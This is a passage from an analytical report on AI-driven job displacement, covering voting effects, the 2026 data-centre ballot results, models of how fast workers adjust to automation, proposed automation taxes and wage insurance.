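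If opinion depends mainly on concern for the economy, a person's own ability to move may matter less than it did for trade. Battiston and colleagues did not test this. They compare respondents by age, education, income, occupation, exposure and political views, but not by whether they could move house or change occupation. Their closest evidence is that the statements drove people further apart if they were over 65, neither working nor studying, or highly exposed to AI. Some of those people would find it hard to relocate or retrain, but age and joblessness affect opinions in many other ways.

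A better test would need little new data, because the researchers sorted respondents into 513 detailed occupations. They could attach Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity score to each occupation, then compare highly exposed people who have high scores with those who have low ones. The scores would still be occupational averages, not measures of each person's own circumstances.

### AI hiring and the 2024 vote

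Votes may respond to the jobs that AI creates as well as those it removes. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) examines the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. For each county, the researchers calculated how the share of job advertisements listing AI skills had changed in each occupation, then weighted those changes by the county's mix of occupations in about 2009.

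A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure, about 0.1 percentage points of all vacancies, increased the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points, with gains of about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. Local economies improved, and moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House, then the Democrats. AI jobs also attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic, so part of the change came from a different mix of voters. Robots, by contrast, had helped the Republicans in 2016.

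The estimate seems too large to be the effect of the AI jobs alone. In a county with 10,000 vacancies and 50,000 voters, it implies that ten more AI vacancies go with 1,700 more Democratic votes. Advertisements for AI skills are probably more common in places that are growing for many reasons. Local growth can also distort this measure more than the exposure formula used for imports, because the measure relies on changes in the county's own vacancies instead of national changes. The result held when Antoniades and colleagues controlled for imports, robots, COVID-19 and local economic trends.

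Even if the estimate is right, it concerns a hiring boom, not displacement. A reward for the party in power would also have favoured the Republicans in 2026, when Donald Trump was president. The composition effect would still help the Democrats, but mainly where AI companies and their customers were hiring.

### Data centres and the November 2026 elections

There is little sign that job losses from AI decided the congressional and state elections of November 2026. Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, had a more visible effect. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) tracked 47 local ballot measures on them, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community.

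Estimates of how much AI affected votes for candidates depend on how pollsters asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, 1% said AI had driven their vote, the lowest of all the options (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). An OpenAI-funded experiment by the pollster TrueDot helps explain the gap. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33% said yes. Apparently, many people will say an issue influenced them if the question assumes it did.

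Voters cared more about other issues. About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Voters' leading worry about data centres was also economic. In the TrueDot survey, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI, which could include much besides jobs.

The results for candidates are mixed. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that, of the 15 House Republicans known by the day after the election to have lost, 13 had records in favour of AI. That shows little without the same figure for Republicans who won,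 since most of the party favoured data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue did hurt Republicans, but also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Democrats made gains across the country in an election about prices and corruption, and the data-centre issue probably helped them a little in some races.

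A data centre does resemble a threshing machine in giving people a local target. Residents can vote against a building next to their subdivision, but not on whether an insurer in another state replaces its clerks. In Cygnal's focus groups, people described data centres as places where "nobody actually works". Their opposition could therefore include some anxiety about jobs that the polls do not record separately.

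Voters wanted the AI industry restrained, even if few had based their vote on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Fear about work was clearest among the young. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met younger union members in Michigan who were frightened about the careers they were starting. Some people worried about spending years and going into debt to learn a skill, only for AI to eliminate the jobs that used it. Moving to another city would not remove that risk. Mamo mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs as possible responses. But he said that politicians did not yet have strong answers and that it would be hard to prove when AI had caused a layoff.

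## How fast automation can go when workers adjust slowly

How much automation a society can absorb in a year depends partly on how quickly displaced workers find comparable work. In a made-up example, each year machines and software displace a share d of the workforce, and a share m of the people already displaced find comparable work. The pool of people still without comparable work grows by d and shrinks by m times its size. It stops changing when it reaches d/m of the workforce, because the two amounts are then equal.

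| | m = 50% | m = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pool if 1% of workers lose their jobs every year | 2% | 5% |
| Highest yearly displacement that keeps the pool at 3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Pool after displacing 10% of workers over ten years | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Pool after displacing 10% of workers over five years | 3.9% | 6.7% |

If voters would tolerate 3% of workers being displaced and still without comparable work, a country where half of this pool find such work each year could automate two and a half times as fast as one where a fifth do. If 1% of workers are displaced each year and a fifth of the pool find comparable work, the pool reaches 2.95% after four years and 3.4% after five, so a country could be automating too fast for years before the pool passes the limit.

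The calculation assumes that d and m stay constant and do not affect each other, and that nobody retires, gives up looking or settles for worse work. Above all, it assumes that the political limit is fixed. In the earlier cases, the reaction depended on who lost work, where they lived and whom they blamed, so a 3% pool might pass unnoticed in one country and bring down a government in another.

In this calculation, the speed of automation does not change the total time that displaced workers spend without comparable work. If m is 20%, each displaced worker waits five years on average, whether 10% of workers lose their jobs over five years or ten. Faster automation only means that more of them are waiting at once. Economists who favour slowing automation therefore have to show that job losses do extra damage when they happen close together, or that workers can use the extra time.

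### Time to leave before pay falls

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model the economy as a set of islands, each a kind of job. A new technology can do the work of some islands, at a cost that falls over time. That cost caps the workers' pay. If a machine can do a clerk's job for $40,000 a year, no employer will pay a clerk more. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a constant rate, so if the machine's cost falls more slowly, more of them leave before their pay drops.

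They estimate that American workers left routine jobs disrupted by automation at only 2.7% a year after 1985. At that rate, fewer than a quarter would have left within ten years. Most of those who stayed were working for lower pay, so the 2.7% is not a rate of leaving unemployment. If m is 2.7% in the d/m formula, displacement of even 0.1% a year would produce a pool of 3.7%. The effect of any limit on the pool therefore depends heavily on whether the pool includes people who still work but earn less.

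Firms in this model do not waste resources by automating. Lehr and Restrepo want to tax the technology because an extra dollar is worth more to workers whose pay has fallen. Their formula for the tax is, in simplified notation,

tax = Σ (W_x / S) × (v_x − 1) × e_x, summed over all groups of workers x.

W_x is the group's total pay, and S is what firms spend on the technology. v_x is the value of an extra dollar to that group relative to the average person, and e_x is the percentage by which the group's pay falls when use of the technology rises by 1%. Suppose clerks earn $100 million, firms spend $50 million on software that replaces them, a dollar is worth 20% more to a clerk than to the average person, and e_x is 0.2. Ignoring other workers, the tax is (100/50) × (1.2 − 1) × 0.2, or 8%. It raises the cost of the $40,000 machine to $43,200, which also raises the cap on clerks' pay. Once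 half the clerks have moved on, the tax halves, other things being equal.

In one study, the recommended tax on automating routine jobs is 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 on the fastest schedule. Without the tax, disrupted workers lose the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their lifetime consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. The tax makes disrupted workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off and reduces the others' gain by 1 to 2 points. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out almost entirely for the first four or five years, to give them time to build up savings and look for other work.

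Lehr and Restrepo do not recommend slowing invention. A tax raises money that the government can hand back, while slower technological improvement only leaves the country poorer in the meantime. Halving the pace of improvement would have lowered overall welfare by 0.42%, even with no tax in place.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast, even from the point of view of a government that cares nothing about inequality. In their model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose some of their skills' value when they move. Their income falls and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery but cannot.

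Suppose faster automation costs a displaced worker $1,000 this year and brings her $1,300 in five years. At a 3% interest rate, the later sum is worth about $1,120 today, so a firm that plans with market interest rates counts the change as a gain. A worker behind on her rent might need a 10% annual return to be willing to wait. The later sum is then worth about $810 to her today, so she is worse off.

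Beraja and Zorzi's tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Displaced workers gain 0.80% in consumption terms, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than the reason for it.

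They also reran the model with workers changing occupations less often, to match recent decades. Displaced workers then gained more from the tax, but the total gain hardly changed, so in this model falling mobility does little to strengthen the case for delaying automation for society as a whole.

### Why some transitions are slow

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) study why some technologies take so long to absorb. When electricity and assembly lines transformed American factories after 1900, older and younger workers moved into the expanding occupations at similar rates, and employment in those occupations grew quickly. After computers spread in the 1980s, pay in the occupations that used them most rose for two decades before employment did. Older workers did not move into those occupations, and all the growth came from young people starting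 their careers.

Adão and colleagues attribute part of the difference to skills. Factory work in 1900 was closer to people's existing jobs than computer-intensive work was in 1980. In their model, people working when computers arrived could expect to see only about half of the eventual adjustment in their lifetimes. If older workers could switch more easily, the welfare lost to the slow transition would be about a third smaller.

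They do not study a tax or a delay, and they do not claim that firms adopt technology too fast. Their results are more useful as a warning about m. If AI creates jobs that resemble those it removes, m could be high. If the new jobs need unfamiliar skills, a clerk in her fifties may wait for retirement while a new graduate gets the work. They do not predict which pattern AI will follow.

### When the queue gets longer

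The d/m sum treats m as a constant, but displaced workers compete for the same courses, advisers and vacancies. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this as a queue:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where U is the number of people waiting, M is the number who get through in a year and Z is the most the system can handle. Without congestion, people finish at a rate ρ of 1.26 a year, or after about ten months on average.

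In his main case, Z is 2.6% of the workforce a year. If nobody gave up, this formula gives a queue of 1.0% of the workforce when displacement is 1% a year, 3.0% when it is 2%, and 6.3% when it is 2.5%. Above 2.6%, the queue would never stop growing. Doubling displacement from 1% to 2% triples the queue, while the simple sum would only double it.

In his model, some displaced workers do leave the labour force for good. He assumes that AI eventually takes over 35% of labour tasks, and compares a path on which adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years with one on which it takes 4.4 years. The same number of workers lose their jobs on both paths, but 8% of them leave the labour force permanently on the slower path and 26% on the faster one. The faster path is worthwhile only if the remaining gain in labour productivity is at least 7.2%, or 12.0% if time outside work has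 no value. Estimates based on OECD work put the gain between 4.1% and 9.4%, so whether it reaches 7.2% depends on which estimate is right.

These thresholds rest on capacity figures that Levy Yeyati assumed rather than estimated. The 7.2% threshold also depends on the assumed amount of automation, and falls to 3.8% if 25% of tasks are automated instead of 35%. The congestion itself is plausible. A worker who joins the queue at its peak costs the others in it an estimated 1.29 years of average earnings, and employers don't bear that cost when they decide on layoffs.

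### Lost customers and missing juniors

Employers may also ignore the effect of layoffs on sales. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas 2026), displaced workers spend less, and every firm in the industry loses sales. In their illustration, AI saves $70 of every $100 in wages, while lost spending costs the industry $35. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of this loss. Each firm therefore automates about 1.9 times as much as would be best for all of them, and even the owners end up poorer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax equal to the part of the loss that a firm ignores, which is $31.50 here. The baseline model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which makes the lost sales larger, but the result holds when they relax this assumption.

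Dismantled teams are also expensive to rebuild. According to *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), the best policy restores teams while enough of them survive, preserves the remaining workforce when fewer do, and lets automation proceed once too few are left to repay the cost of rebuilding. On this view, if a government waits too long, letting automation finish may be the best option left.

Not every model implies that firms automate too fast. In Asriyan (2026), automating junior jobs shifts earnings to later in life, so fewer people start careers that depend on experience, and experienced workers become scarce. The economy can end up poorer, but the transition is efficient in the sense that no policy could prevent this without hurting someone. Such a policy would hurt today's senior staff, for example, who get higher pay without having had low pay as juniors. A government could still decide that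 preventing the damage is worth their loss.

### Objections to a tax on automation

Slowing automation delays gains that most workers share. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero, because the harm from reduced investment outweighs the benefit to unskilled workers. However, they compare long-run outcomes, so they do not test a tax that ends when displaced workers have moved or retired. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, recommend such a tax, but only while today's routine workers are still in the labour force.

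Foreign competition is a harder problem for a country acting alone. Suppose a robot does a task for $77 at home or abroad, and shipping adds $5. An 8% tax raises the cost at home to about $83, so buyers import for $82 and the local worker still loses the job. A tariff could close the gap but might provoke retaliation. AI services are even easier to buy from abroad, since a company can send its paperwork to a model running in another country.

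Governments would also struggle to tax the right technology. In one of Lehr and Restrepo's scenarios, the best tax in 1996 was 4.5% on machines that replaced clerks and 6.1% on machines that replaced production workers. For Chinese imports in 2000, it was 8.5% on leather goods and under 1% on plastics. Nobody could have set these rates at the time, because the evidence for them came later. AI makes the task harder because the same model may replace a translator and help a doctor. A tax on computing power would apply to both uses, and a tax on each automated task would require inspectors to know what every firm has automated.

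Removing existing tax advantages for machines may be easier. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) found that American taxes favoured capital over labour and encouraged too much automation. They estimated that the best tax rates on capital and labour would raise employment by 4%. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea has cut its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada has put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles.

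### The best speed and the speed that voters accept

The policy with the highest total welfare may not be the one that wins an election, because welfare calculations add up everyone's gains and losses, while elections count votes, often place by place. In Lehr and Restrepo's estimates, the tax that is best overall reduces the 8% gain of workers in safe jobs by 1 to 2 points. If those workers are the majority and vote only in their own interest, they will reject it. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, model the policy that workers would choose by majority vote.

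Voters may also want automation to go more slowly than is optimal in the models, as the American votes against data centres in 2026 suggest. Restricting data centres may slow AI, but it raises no money for displaced workers and does not target the uses of AI that replace them.

Politics can also push governments to move too fast. In 1990 Colombia planned to open its economy to imports gradually, but its leaders came to worry that firms would not believe in a slow reform and that opponents would have time to stop it, so they cut most tariffs within two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3% of workers left disrupted industries each year, and that only a rate of 20% would have justified the speed. Under the reform they estimate would have been best, a quarter of the original protection would have remained after ten years. A temporary tax to slow automation carries the same risk as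 a gradual trade reform, since its supporters have years to make it permanent.

### Is there a political limit?

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay by an author who has studied the China trade shock, predicts that a populist backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Backlash here means demands for punitive policies, beyond the anxiety that polls already show. If everyone in the pool counted as unemployed, a two-point limit would allow displacement of 1% a year with m at 50%, or 0.4% with m at 20%.

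The author calls the figure "obviously arbitrary". It rests on estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the party in the White House by about one point, so two points would have been enough to change the winner in 2024. Those estimates come mostly from recessions, when output and employment fell together. With AI, unemployment could rise during a boom, and the essay suggests that people shut out of a boom would be angrier than people in a slump. Voters can also punish a president for unemployment without wanting limits on technology, so an election loss is different from a backlash against AI.

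National unemployment may be the wrong measure. Chinese imports changed voting in exposed places without a large rise in the national rate, and people who give up looking for work, accept lower pay or never get a first job do not count as newly unemployed. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists' typical forecast for 2030 under rapid AI progress was 6% unemployment. That is 1.9 points above the October 2026 rate of 4.1%, a rise just short of the proposed limit. The same economists expected a more substantial fall in the share of people working or looking for work.

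The limit probably also depends on whom displaced workers know. The essay cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. If so, job losses among well-connected office workers could affect more votes than the same number of job losses in an isolated town.

There is therefore no good evidence for a fixed national limit, whether two points or any other number. The vote estimates suggest that governments lose support steadily as unemployment rises, with no threshold at which backlash suddenly begins.

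### Raising m instead

A country with displacement (d) of 1% and an m of 20% has a d/m of 5%. To meet a limit of 3%, it can cut d to 0.6% or raise m to 33%. Cutting d means slowing automation, which gives up output every year. Raising m costs public money but keeps the output, so it is the better choice where it works.

Wage insurance is the best-tested way to get displaced workers back into jobs quickly. An American programme for workers displaced by trade pays those aged 50 or over up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, with no training required, according to a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. A 50-year-old whose pay falls from $50,000 to $32,000 could receive up to $9,000 a year, but a 45-year-old with the same loss would be too young to qualify.

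*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age rule to compare workers just old enough to qualify with those just too young. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The paper also found that the programme paid for itself, even under cautious assumptions. This evidence is strong for people of about 50 but weaker for a 25-year-old who has no high wage to insure.

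Wage insurance raises m less than these results suggest, because the sum counts only comparable work. A worker who takes the $32,000 job leaves unemployment but stays in the pool, and her payments stop after two years. The study did not address the political question of whether she is still angry then.

Wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings, according to Virginia data in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). Training is also limited by the queue that Levy Yeyati describes. His peak of 2.6% of the workforce would be nearly 4 million Americans a year, while the main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find work without the programme, but it could not grow a hundredfold when needed. In his model, doubling capacity from the start cuts the productivity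 gain needed to justify fast adoption from 7.2% to 3.4%. Capacity that grows by 5% a year lowers it only to 6.5%, so money spent on training capacity before a wave of layoffs is worth much more than money spent during one.

Job-search assistance can take jobs from people who did not receive it, according to a French study by Bruno Crépon and colleagues that Levy Yeyati cites. If vacancies are scarce, a programme may look successful in a trial but raise worker mobility (m) very little when everyone takes part.

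Relocation aid persuaded people to move in small trials, but it faces the same limit. More housing in rich cities would reach many more people but takes years to build. Neither helps workers much if their occupation is shrinking everywhere.

Portable benefits, which stay with a worker who changes employer or moves, remove one cost of leaving a job. The closest evidence comes from the American rule on unemployment benefits for people who follow a relocating spouse, which raised migration. Judging by the Guangdong survey, benefits that survive a layoff might also reduce fear of robots. Less fear would not change m, but it could raise the limit.

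A government could instead compensate displaced workers and leave automation untaxed. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that it would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to help as much as their tax on automation. If 1% of a workforce of 150 million lost their jobs each year, the supplements would cost $30 billion a year. With the tax, the government avoids this expense, but other workers and later generations consume less.

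### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious plans have come from AI companies. In an October 2025 policy paper, Anthropic floated taxes on computing power, sovereign wealth funds and an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a robot tax. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers are unlikely to settle anything, because the public has not yet decided what it wants and the companies are designing the terms themselves.

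The main weakness of the trade assistance programme is that officials must certify that trade caused each layoff, which is slow and subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the programme's payments rise by less than one cent for every dollar of income that workers lose to trade. A similar programme for AI would have the same weakness, and proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, because there are no import statistics to use as evidence. Wage insurance for anyone who loses a job would avoid the problem, but it would cost more.

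Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, assess taxes on robots, computing power and tokens, the units of text that AI models process. According to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office and professional workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon. If so, governments could watch existing labour statistics for workers moving from office and professional jobs into manual ones, as a sign that the tax may be worthwhile.

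In May 2026, American state bills on AI and work mostly limited surveillance of employees and automated decisions about hiring and firing. No state or federal bill dealt with displacement on the scale the companies described. China's October guidelines on the pace of AI went further, though they set no numerical limit.

The essay's author prefers rules that take effect only if unemployment passes a set level, such as a commitment by AI companies to share profits and compensate people who lose their jobs. Such a rule avoids paying for a crisis that may never come. In the example with d at 1% and m at 20%, a rule triggered at 2% would take effect in the third year, about two years before the pool passed 3%. That is enough time to start sending payments, but probably not to train teachers or build homes.
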